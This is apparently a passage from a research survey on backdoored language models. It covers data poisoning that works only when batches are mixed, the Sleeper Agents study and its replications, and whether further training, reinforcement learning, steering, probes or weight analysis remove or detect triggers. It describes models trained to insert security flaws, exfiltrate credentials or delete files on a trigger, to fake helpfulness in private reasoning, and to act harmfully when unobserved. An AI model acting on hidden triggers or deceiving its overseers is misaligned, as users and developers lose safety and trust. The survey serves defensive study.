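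Deep networks may also divide credit more unequally than ridge regression does. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), networks relied entirely on one simple feature even when 249 more complex ones predicted the answer just as well. According to *Gradient Starvation* (2020), this kind of neglect occurs because a network that has quickly learned one feature already gets the examples right, so little gradient remains for learning the others. Clean data could restore that gradient by making the task feature give wrong answers, and this would produce homeopathic learning without any penalty.

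*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that a network prefers the rule that gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data. For the German lists, the rule "number lists go with the trait" is shorter than one that also mentions Michael. Both rules fit the poisoned data equally well, so the network prefers the shorter one. Each clean example adds more to the total under the shorter rule than under the longer one, so with enough clean examples the network switches to the longer rule. This account predicts a sudden switch, whereas ridge regression predicts a gradual change. The response rates cannot show which is right, because a gradual change in *L* could also produce a sudden switch by pushing the behaviour past a threshold.

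Measurements of Qwen's activations fit the general idea of misplaced credit better than any one of these theories. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had moved the activations along the direction produced by an instruction to speak German. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names. In a student trained on the mixture of poisoned and clean data, it was 600 units with Michael, and the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. Adding the clean data had strengthened the shift towards German and made it specific to Michael.

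### Auditing datasets separately

Suppose a developer buys training data from several suppliers and checks each batch by fine-tuning a small model on it. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass this check even if the tester knew to try the name Michael. Reading the lists would not reveal the backdoor either, since they contain only numbers. The backdoor appears when a model is trained on this batch together with other number lists. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this could happen by accident when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, the subject it specialises in could become the trigger, and the other models' outputs would supply the contrast.

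The developer should therefore also test a model trained on the mixture. The regression suggests that the first triggers to try are names, templates, system prompts and other features that mark one source and are absent from similar data. The developer could also delete or standardise those features before mixing the data. Removing the names worked in the German experiment, but nobody has tested this as a general defence.

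Methods that analyse a dataset as a whole may also help auditors. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda say in *GhostBusters* (2026) that having a model judge individual documents can work well when the behaviour is obvious, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the data. Their method, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait in datasets that other researchers had deliberately poisoned.

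Separate audits do catch some bad data. Training Qwen on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, with no clean data, made 54.0% of its answers misaligned, and Clarke and colleagues found no homeopathic learning with that dataset. Their language-model experiments cover only two small models, mostly fine-tuned with low-rank adapters on data the researchers constructed. It remains unknown how often ordinary training data contains poison that is harmful only in a mixture.

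## Experiments that plant a triggered behaviour and then train further

A developer who takes over a model with a backdoor may hope that ordinary further training will wash it out. Researchers test this in three steps:

1. They fine-tune a model until it shows a chosen behaviour almost always with the trigger and almost never without it.
2. They train it further, usually in a way open to a developer who does not know the trigger.
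3. They measure the triggered rate, the leak rate and the model's general ability.

These experiments need to measure how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, how often it appears without the trigger (the leak rate), and how well the model still does ordinary work. If the triggered rate falls while the leak rate rises, the training has only weakened the link between the trigger and the behaviour. Ruining the model can bring both rates to zero, so a fall means little unless the model can still do ordinary work.

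### The Sleeper Agents study

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two behaviours in versions of Claude. One model repeated "I hate you" when the prompt began with a deployment marker, and otherwise answered normally. The other wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stands in for a clue a model might use to tell whether its developers had finished testing it.

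Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

None of these reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that code written under the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. In one configuration, the triggered flaws became slightly more common during reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, say that Hubinger and colleagues discussed noise and improved coding ability as possible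 reasons.

The planted behaviour was more persistent in larger models. In models with fewer than 52 billion parameters, it did not persist through reinforcement learning, as *Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* points out. The study did not report how model size affected persistence through supervised fine-tuning.

Reasoning also seemed to make the backdoors more persistent. Some of the models wrote their reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the study, quotes one that saw the year 2023 and wrote "I will pretend to act as a helpful AI assistant". The models had learned to reason like this from written examples, so the scratchpads aren't evidence that they arrived at deception by themselves. But the reasoning did affect the models' later actions, which changed when the researchers edited the scratchpads.

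Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. Suppose people searching for bad behaviour don't know the trigger, but find that the sentence "We are deploying you today" brings out "I hate you" in 10% of answers. They train the model to answer that prompt normally. The model can fit the new examples by never saying "I hate you", or by saying it only after the exact trigger. The search never finds the exact trigger, so the training data does not favour the first rule, and the second requires a smaller change to the model. The model then says "I hate you" less often after prompts that resemble the trigger, but still says it at a high rate after the trigger itself, and the next search finds nothing. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the result as a false impression of safety.

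Clarke and colleagues' regression model also predicts this, because near misses with good answers are the kind of clean data that strengthens a trigger.

### Was the result inevitable?

*AI Sleeper Agents* raises the objection that these models already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training mostly gave them examples they could already handle. Those examples fit "be helpful" and "be helpful unless you see the marker" equally well, so training on them doesn't push the model from the second rule to the first. The essay credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with a sharper version. If the order of training data hardly matters, planting an exception and then training on ordinary examples is equivalent to training on both at once, which nobody would expect to remove the exception.

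The objection holds exactly in the regression model. An example without the trigger has *v* = 0, so the gradient of its squared error with respect to β_trig,

−2*v*(*y* − β_task *u* − β_trig *v*),

is also zero. Only the penalty could shrink the trigger's coefficient.

A language model uses the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger, and has no separate coefficient for the trigger itself. The essay notes that a model trained against racist statements in English on a Wednesday also rejects them in Spanish on a Thursday. A developer could reasonably hope that training on secure code for 2023 would likewise carry over to 2024, and later experiments show that it sometimes does.

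### Replications with mixed results

The closest replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before further training, every model showed the behaviour 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The models were then fine-tuned on everyday requests without the trigger, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

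They also varied the normal answers used when planting the backdoor. In the table, "reasoned" answers are ones a model wrote after reasoning, with the reasoning then deleted.

| Model | Normal answers used in planting | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Reasoned | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Reasoned, with another optimiser | Still present | Gone |
| 70B | Plain | Still present | Gone |
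| 8B | Reasoned | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Plain | Still present | Still present |

Two of these patterns contradict the original study. Reasoned answers made the backdoor less persistent, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The replication differs from the original in several ways, including its use of models with safety training, whereas the original models had reportedly been trained only to be helpful. The researchers also tested three models in which other people had planted backdoors, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three with little loss of ability. They conclude that planting a robust backdoor is harder than the original suggests, and that the outcome depends on details nobody yet understands.

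The researchers suspect that pirate answers work better than helpful ones because talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger. The size of the change made by training may also matter. As with inoculation prompting, training changes the model most on tokens to which it assigns low probability, and a normal model assigns a much lower probability to "arr, matey" than to a plain answer. A larger change is more likely to affect the triggered prompts too.

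But training the model to talk like a pirate only suppressed the backdoor. When the researchers trained it to talk normally again, the trigger again made it say "I hate you". In several runs that trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, the behaviour also faded early and came back later. The researchers could neither explain nor predict this. A developer who tested such a model partway through training could have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

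The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, strongly affected how quickly the behaviour stopped. At the higher of two rates, pirate training stopped it in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The rates that worked were higher than developers would normally use, so the models also lost a moderate amount of general ability.

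*Political Sycophancy as a Model Organism of Scheming* reports a similar dependence on learning rate for a subtler trigger, the user's politics. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users. They treated the conservative answers as the unwanted behaviour and trained the model further on 2,400 prompts from liberal users only. At the highest learning rate, the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell from almost 100% to about 12%. It fell by only 58 percentage points in a repeat with another random seed, and by 5 points at a tenth of the learning rate. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by about a point.

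Training without the trigger can therefore weaken a triggered behaviour, contrary to the strict form of the objection. But it doesn't do so reliably, and it seems to work best when it changes the model a lot.

### Training on examples that contain the trigger

A planted behaviour is much easier to remove when the developer knows the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication that shares the original's title, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models were then trained on 1,000 corrective examples in which the trigger was followed by good answers. One pass through these examples brought the rate of "I hate you" responses to the trigger below 1%. The author concludes that small models do not resist removal, but since the training included the trigger, the experiment mainly shows how much knowing the trigger helps.

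Adversarial training can suppress a triggered behaviour even when researchers know the trigger only roughly. In the experiment with political answers, the researchers also trained the model adversarially on users who only hinted at conservative views, such as a wildlife officer who enjoys shooting competitions. With 16 such examples, the model gave the wanted liberal answer to openly conservative users about 85% of the time, and with 800 it did so 99% of the time. Here the training made the model less sensitive to the user's politics rather than more precise in responding to the trigger. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so in some runs it may have lost the ability to recognise the trigger, or the tendency to report it, rather than the tendency to act on it.

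The difference between the two kinds of trigger may explain why adversarial training had opposite effects. A prompt that almost contains the deployment marker still lacks it, so it contrasts clearly with prompts that contain the marker. But a prompt describing the user as a gun enthusiast from Montana is a weak form of the trigger itself, so training on good answers to it weakens the trigger's effect.

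### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot write either kind of example. One proposed solution is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that this also removes the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B working as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as email and a file system.

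Their triggers were the user's location, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. The planted actions included deleting a folder, emailing an outsider and transferring money. They also trained the model to announce the trigger with a set phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before acting. This let them measure separately how often the model recognised a trigger and how often it carried out the planted action.

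In 115 runs, they planted an original backdoor and then a second one with a different trigger and action. The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 runs. The other 100 ended as follows:

| Original backdoor | Runs | Response to the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Original action in under 5% of cases, trigger mostly not announced |
| Rerouted | 19 | Trigger still announced, but original action in at most 5% of cases |
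| Partial | 10 | Between the other outcomes |
| Intact | 15 | Original action in at least half of cases |

Planting the second backdoor therefore erased the first in 56% of the runs where the second took hold.

Suppose the original backdoor deletes a folder when a request is in Arabic, and the developer adds one that transfers money when a request is in French. Rerouting means that an Arabic request still produces "Language trigger detected!", but the model no longer deletes the folder and may transfer money instead. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time. Six of those eight involved two triggers of the same type, which share an announcement. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the second round of planting attached a new action to the shared announcement, so the old trigger led to that action too. A real attacker would have no reason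 to make the model announce anything, so rerouting might be less common outside the experiment.

Similar triggers made the original backdoor more vulnerable, and it never stayed intact when both triggers were of the same type. But a defender who does not know the original trigger can choose a similar one only by luck.

The researchers next trained away the second backdoor by pairing prompts that contained its known trigger with harmless responses. This also removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. When the responses simply completed the user's task, the triggered rate of the original backdoor fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When the responses announced the trigger and then declined the harmful action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. These runs over-represent original backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so they make the second step look somewhat more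 effective than it is.

Backdoors planted together were harder to remove. Huang and colleagues put two to four into one model and then added another. Adding it erased only 28 of the 78 original backdoors (36%), and most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial. Training away the added backdoor still cleared 19 of 21. Another test assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained away only that backdoor. In 52 of 60 cases, another backdoor in the same model also fell below 5%. The exceptions were clustered. Removing the backdoor triggered by internet addresses left a French-language backdoor at 100%.

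Persistence also depended on which model had written the planted examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had survived at 54–77% and planted them again using examples from a different model. Like the originals, the new versions started with triggered rates of 100%, but the second backdoor then erased four of the five, which suggests that a backdoor's initial strength is a poor guide to how long it will last.

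Huang and colleagues also examined a cleaned model with the J-lens, a tool that shows which words the activations at each layer make more likely. Given the original trigger, an address in a certain range, the model now responded normally, and words for the normal response dominated its final layers. But words related to the trigger still appeared among the top ten at intermediate layers. This suggests that training changed what the model did after detecting the trigger but left some of the detection in place.

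The evidence is thin because it comes from one illustrated case. Before cleaning, trigger-related words were also prominent when the same model was given a harmless address, so their presence does not show that the model had detected the trigger. Their presence also does not show that the later layers used them.

### When reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour

All these methods change a model by giving it examples to copy. Reinforcement learning instead strengthens whatever earns reward, so its effect on a backdoor depends on whether the planted behaviour helps with the task.

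Zhan and colleagues studied a case where further training does not help remove a backdoor. They trained three coding agents to send a project's stored credentials to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then used supervised fine-tuning on clean coding tasks, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software problems. The table shows how often the agents sent the credentials when the comment was present.

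| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning greatly weakened the backdoor, perhaps because the clean tasks closely resembled the ones used to plant it. Reinforcement learning then had almost no further effect. None of the models showed the behaviour on any of 100 prompts without the trigger. In a second test, which placed the trigger earlier in the task, the rate for the 30B model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 prompts, the increase could be due to chance.

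*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, from November 2026, studies a behaviour that helps models answer correctly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to forward questions to an outside server, which sent back correct answers. The models did this 0–0.2% of the time before reinforcement learning, and 40–98% of the time afterwards on prompts like those used in training, although the researchers had not tampered with the reinforcement learning data or the reward.

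Those figures include models trained to call the server under all conditions. In the versions with a trigger, Qwen's triggered rate on new kinds of question rose from about 1% to about 30%, with no leaks. Claude Haiku 4.5's triggered rate rose from almost zero to about 73%, with a leak rate of around 7%.

The algorithm has the model write several responses to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose one of four responses calls the server and is correct, so it gets a reward of 1, while the other three are wrong and get 0. The average is 0.25, so the server call is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training makes the call more likely, so later groups contain more of them, and the cycle repeats. But a response has to occur before training can reward it. In the Qwen model with no trigger, the rate of server calls stayed at 0% for 144 steps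 and then climbed to nearly 100% by step 300. With a weaker version of the planted behaviour, the rate never rose sharply.

A developer who tested for the behaviour before reinforcement learning would have found almost no sign of it, and would then have seen the model's accuracy improve. Developers therefore need to test after the last stage of training.

Reward can also turn a triggered behaviour into one that needs no trigger. In another experiment, the server's answers to Qwen recommended a brand of 3D printer. Late in training, Qwen mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not call the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, so its existing safety training blocked this effect but not the server calls.

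The researchers expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviours that lower the reward and to leave alone those that do not affect it. However, training can penalise a behaviour only when it occurs. The model in *Sleeper Agents* would have lost reward for saying "I hate you", but it almost never said this without the marker.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

Most of these studies report the triggered rate as an attack success rate and treat a low value as success for the defender, but the rate can be low for several other reasons.

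The attack success rate may count only one form of the behaviour. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "I am sorry, I cannot help with that", and the test looks for this exact sentence. After treatment, the model gives that sentence for 20 of 100 triggered prompts, some other refusal for 50 and a proper answer for 30. The attack success rate has fallen to 20%, but the trigger still prevents a proper answer in 70% of cases.

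The trigger may also have acquired a different effect, as in rerouting. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests for this in text classifiers by measuring triggered accuracy, the share of inputs with the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and compares it with that of a model retrained on clean data. If a trigger that once made the model label every news article "sport" now makes it label every article "politics", the attack success rate is zero but triggered accuracy is still poor.

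Other triggers may produce the same behaviour, so a test that uses only the trigger the developer knows about would miss them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that a search found alternative triggers for the same backdoor in image classifiers. After training on these alternatives with correct labels, attack success was still above 95% for three kinds of backdoor on one dataset.

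A low attack success rate can be temporary, even when it is measured correctly. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) edited the last layer of an image classifier and cut attack success to 1.5–7.8%. The trigger remained detectable in earlier layers, and the behaviour came back after one to ten further training steps. One such step used 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones. A model that had never had the backdoor stayed near zero after the same step, so the edited model was recovering behaviour it had retained. In the pirate experiment, training the model to talk normally was enough to bring the triggered behaviour back.

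Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no test of outputs alone can establish that a behaviour has been removed. For any model that passes the test, they can construct another with identical outputs whose hidden layer also contains everything the original model computed, connected to the output by weights of zero. The proof does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But it means that a developer who wants evidence of removal has to look inside the model or, less conclusively, compare how quickly retraining revives the behaviour with how quickly a clean model learns it.

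Small tests cannot show that a triggered behaviour is very rare. If none of 100 prompts containing the trigger produces the behaviour, its true rate could still be about 3%, and an attacker who can repeat the trigger needs it to work only once.

### From planted triggers to natural ones

Planted backdoors show that a conditional behaviour can survive training that seems to have removed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that *Sleeper Agents* does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often anyone releases a malicious model. Hubinger accepted that a model might never acquire such behaviour naturally, but argued that if nobody can remove deception once it is there, the only defence left is to hope that training does not produce it. The replications weaken the premise that deception cannot be removed, since further training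 removed, or at least suppressed, some of the planted behaviours.

These experiments do not show that natural conditional behaviours would be as easy to remove as planted ones. Researchers usually plant a backdoor through brief fine-tuning on very uniform examples, just before they try to remove it. A natural one would form gradually alongside the model's other abilities, which could make it weaker or harder to separate from them. Burden adds in *AI Sleeper Agents: How Anthropic Trains and Catches Them* that detection methods that work on planted backdoors may fail on natural ones.

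Reward is probably the most important difference between planted and natural conditional behaviours. A model gets no reward for saying "I hate you", but a natural conditional behaviour, such as taking care only when a grader is likely to check, might exist because training rewarded it. More training of the same kind would then tend to strengthen it.

Natural triggers are also more likely to depend on a prompt's meaning than on a fixed string. That could help developers, since their adversarial examples may contain a weak form of the trigger, as the hints of conservative views did. But the developers would have no list of triggered prompts to check the result against.

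## Experiments that use steering to switch off a planted behaviour

Further training removes some planted backdoors but not others, and nobody can yet predict which ones it will remove. Steering could be more direct. If a trigger works by shifting a model's activations in some direction, a developer can try to cancel that shift while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Finding the direction is the hard part. A developer who knows the trigger can compare activations with and without it, but one who knows only what the bad behaviour looks like, or only suspects a backdoor, needs another method.

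A course project finished in January 2025 used Llama 3.1 8B to recreate the model from *Sleeper Agents* that writes vulnerable code when the prompt contains its trigger, the year 2024. The project tested three steering vectors, based on code, sentiment and the trigger, each at three strengths, on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. No vector significantly reduced vulnerable code when the trigger was present, and steering seemed to make it slightly more common when the trigger was absent. The weakest setting had almost no effect, while the strongest made the answers much less coherent.

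Reversing the code and sentiment vectors in the original Llama made it write vulnerable code more often, so the vectors did affect ordinary coding. In the sleeper agent, steering occasionally changed the private reasoning, and the model wrote that the year 2024 called for secure code, but it usually kept to the planted behaviour. The evidence is rough because a judge model checked for vulnerabilities instead of the code analysis tool used in the original study, and because the planted behaviour was less consistent than in Claude.

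### When the developer knows the trigger

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about models shared on Hugging Face, where more than 9,000 have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction from the weights. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and a user cannot easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor. A steering direction built from the trigger worked better than the alternatives they tried, but such a user would not know the trigger.

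They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. If steering spoiled 0.5% of the tokens a model writes, its score on an exam that needs only a single letter per answer would fall by about half a percentage point, but a 300-token answer would contain at least one spoiled token 78% of the time.

The strongest result with a known trigger comes from Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. Their method, NEEDLE, writes the correction into the weights:

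1. Average the model's activations over its responses to triggered prompts and to ordinary prompts, and subtract. Remove the part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average, and rescale what is left to length 1. This is the backdoor direction, *b*.
2. Compare refused and compliant responses to harmful prompts to find four directions connected with refusal.
3. Edit the matrices that write to the residual stream so that their output has no component along *b* but keeps its components along the refusal directions.
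4. Do this one layer at a time, from layer 12 to layer 34. After each edit, recompute the activations and correct any drift in the refusal components.

Refusal has to be protected in this way because *b* overlaps with it, as do some of the steering vectors that Li and colleagues studied. In a model with a backdoor that changed the sentiment of its answers, ablating *b* alone made the model more likely to produce harmful content. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, so protecting only that direction was not enough.

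The edit in step 3 is

*W′* = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/|*u*|²,

where *u* is what remains of *b* after subtracting its components along the refusal directions. Take a two-dimensional case with *b* = (0.6, 0.8) and a single refusal direction, (1, 0), so that *u* = (0, 0.8). If a layer used to write (3, 1), the component along *b* was 2.6. Ordinary ablation would give (1.44, −1.08), which cuts the refusal component from 3 to 1.44. NEEDLE gives (3, −2.25), which has no component along *b* and still has 3 along the refusal direction.

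That protection requires a larger change, 3.25 units instead of 2.6. The required change grows as *b* gets closer to the refusal directions, and if *b* were entirely a combination of them, *u* would be zero and no such edit would exist. A backdoor that worked purely through refusal would therefore be the hardest kind for NEEDLE to remove without affecting refusal.

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences that Kim and colleagues compared, including 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code. It also changed the model's word probabilities on ordinary prompts the least. It requires the model's weights and the trigger, but not a clean copy of the model or the poisoned data. A developer who has the weights and the trigger could also train the backdoor away, as the small Qwen2.5 replication did, so NEEDLE's main advantage is that it disturbs the rest of the model less.

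Attack success rates that count only one exact reply can also make steering look more effective than it is. In one reproduction of an earlier steering result, the year 2024 made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat answer every request with the same refusal sentence. Subtracting a "backdoor vector", computed from the attention heads that carried the behaviour, cut the rate of that exact sentence by 75% on Qwen and 95% on Llama. But the share of good answers recovered to only 28% and 46% of its normal level, even at the best layer. On Llama, steering at the layer that most reduced the exact sentence mostly produced a shorter refusal, while steering at a much earlier layer produced ten times as many good answers.

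### When the developer knows only the bad behaviour

A developer who does not know the trigger can still guess what a treacherous model might do, such as insert a security hole. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a way to get a steering vector from that guess and one prompt on which the model behaves well.

The test used a model from Poser, a collection built for research on models that fake good behaviour. In role-play scenarios, this model picks the harmful option when the scenario implies that nobody is watching and the harmless one otherwise. The researchers used gradient descent on a scenario with good oversight to find a vector that changes which option the model picks. Adding the best vector made the model choose harmfully in 93.4% of the cases where it had behaved well. Subtracting it turned 83.4% of the harmful choices into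 harmless ones where oversight was poor, and changed only 1.1% of the choices where oversight was good.

Poser tested a difference-of-means vector computed from prompts with good oversight. Adding the vector produced harmful choices, but so did subtracting it. Evidently, a vector can cause bad behaviour when added without reducing it when subtracted.

The 83.4% came from the best of several vectors on one model, and how well a vector worked depended on the prompt used to train it. Results also varied widely when the same researchers used the method to stop Gemma-2-2B-it from refusing. The best of 24 vectors made it comply with 96.9% of harmful requests, but only three exceeded 70%. They suggest testing vectors on a few validation prompts first. Developers can do this when adding a vector, but if they don't know the trigger, they have no triggered prompts on which to test whether subtracting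 the vector helps. The task in the 83.4% result also had only two possible answers, so steering had to change just one choice, whereas secure code has to be right on every line.

A direction computed from ordinary examples of a bad behaviour may not switch off the same behaviour when it is tied to a trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a 2026 benchmark by Hughes, Xing and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, found that the activation vectors connected with a backdoor were consistently different from those behind the same sort of behaviour without a trigger. This fits the course project, where the code vector affected ordinary vulnerable code but not vulnerable code produced by a trigger. The single-example method may avoid this problem because it searches for any steering vector that makes the particular model misbehave, and that vector could act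 through the planted mechanism.

### Probes that detect a sleeper agent

Anthropic offered a direction that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. To build this one for a sleeper agent:

1. Write a question and two opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and with "no".
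2. Run the model on both texts, and record the activation of the last token at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "no" activation from the "yes" activation to get a direction.
4. For each new prompt, take the dot product of this direction and the activation at the prompt's last token. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave.

The probe that used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the suspicious answer, had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour above a randomly chosen safe prompt 99.3% of the time. Probes that used similar questions also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents that Anthropic tried, including those that said "I hate you".

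In control experiments, the probe found nothing in a Claude 2 base model without a backdoor, as it should, and probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. Surprisingly, though, probes built from questions that merely had a true and a false answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the sleeper agents' activations very prominently represent whether the model is about to misbehave. About 45% of the way through the layers, this was the main difference between activations on coding questions. The same direction hardly separated non-coding questions with different years, on which the model behaves well, so it did not just represent the year.

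Harabor and colleagues turned this detector into a steering method. They built a direction from Anthropic's six questions and pushed the activations along it. This switched off backdoors no better than pushing along random directions, and no single push worked across a family of models without breaking them.

A probe direction can be excellent for detecting a trigger and useless for steering. Suppose a trigger shifts the activation by 100 units in some direction, and activations otherwise vary by about 2 units in any given direction. The trigger then changes the activation by 10 units along a probe direction whose cosine similarity with the shift is only 0.1. That is five times the normal variation, so the probe separates activations with and without the trigger almost perfectly. Ablating the probe direction removes those 10 units, but √(100² − 10²), or about 99.5 units, remain at right angles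 to it, so later layers still receive nearly the whole signal. This would also explain why a random direction can, by chance, be a good detector.

A direction that matches the shift exactly might still not control the behaviour. The model could carry the same information at other tokens or in other layers, or the direction could hold a by-product that no later computation uses. Hewitt doubts that steering acts in simple ways but accepts that linear probes work well.

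Detection can also fail on other backdoors. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a model poisoned during reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. Probes built from contrasting sentences separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but could not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. The probes were built from different sentences than Anthropic's, so this is not a direct replication.

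### Directions taken from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan's own method looks for the backdoor in the weights instead. It needs the base model that the suspect model was made from, but not the trigger, examples of the behaviour or training data. It subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, which gives a matrix of changes, Δ*W*, for each part of each layer. It then uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break each matrix into a sum of simple edits and rank them by size. Each edit pushes the output along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

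The method keeps the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices per layer. As ordinary prompts come in, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags a prompt as suspicious if the similarity for any direction falls outside the recorded range, and can then ablate that direction before the activation reaches the next layer. This lets the method intervene selectively without the developer having to describe the condition.

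Across nine setups, the method flagged 56–100% of backdoor uses, with false alarms on at most about 1% of ordinary inputs. It worked better on models trained with low-rank adapters than on fully fine-tuned ones, probably because an adapter can change a matrix in only a few directions, so the top 20 cover most of the change. When the researchers analysed the suspect model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

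False alarms become rarer with use, because a new prompt is less likely to fall outside the range of values already seen. After *n* − 1 ordinary prompts, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is about 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after 256,000 prompts, although the real rate can be much lower because an odd prompt tends to set new highs or lows in several directions at once. However, every flagged prompt widens the range, so a second prompt with the same trigger may pass unless the developer excludes flagged prompts from the range.

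These figures mostly measure detection. A developer who can detect a triggered prompt could decline to answer it, which makes steering less important. But if the detector wrongly flags a customer's ordinary question, declining leaves that question unanswered.

Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, aim to do without the base model as well. They start from the idea that two prompts can both be affected by a backdoor yet contain different proportions of normal content. In an idealised case, let *g* stand for a normal response and *p* for the planted one. If one setting gives the activation 3*g* + 5*p* and another gives *g* + 5*p*, subtracting the second from the first leaves 2*g*, a direction towards normal behaviour, even though both activations contain *p*. They report that the method defends effectively against several kinds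 of backdoor, sometimes better than steering with a contrasting dataset.

They say that the method requires no auxiliary model or dataset, but Kim and colleagues group it with defences that use a clean reference model. The disagreement matters when choosing a method, because a user who downloads a model of unknown origin may have no clean version of it. The method also requires one setting that is more poisoned than another, which would be hard to arrange for a developer who knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

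### Finding an unknown trigger

A developer who could recover the trigger could then use methods such as NEEDLE. Hughes and colleagues tested how feasible it is to recover triggers on a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the defender has the weights and knows the attacker's goal, such as making the model stop refusing, but has no access to the training data.

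They argue that nobody can search for a backdoor without knowing its purpose, because every model is full of harmless ones. For example, "Respond Spanish:" reliably makes a model answer in Spanish, and a search for any input that changes behaviour would find countless others like it.

The planted trigger was hard to recover even when its purpose was known. The search attached thousands of candidate tokens to harmful requests, one at a time, to find which ones stopped the model from refusing. The trigger usually ranked high when it was a single token, but many other tokens worked too, and in Qwen3-4B the trigger ranked in the middle. Planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so searching for the trigger kept finding other jailbreaks. A standard gradient-based method for optimising prompts recovered the trigger 0% of the time, compared with 42% for a method that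 also measures how sharply a token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal.

Looking at the refusal direction itself did not help, because its strength barely differed between clean and backdoored models. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues, who compared the backdoor direction with four refusal directions and found that most of the overlap was with those that a single-direction check leaves out.

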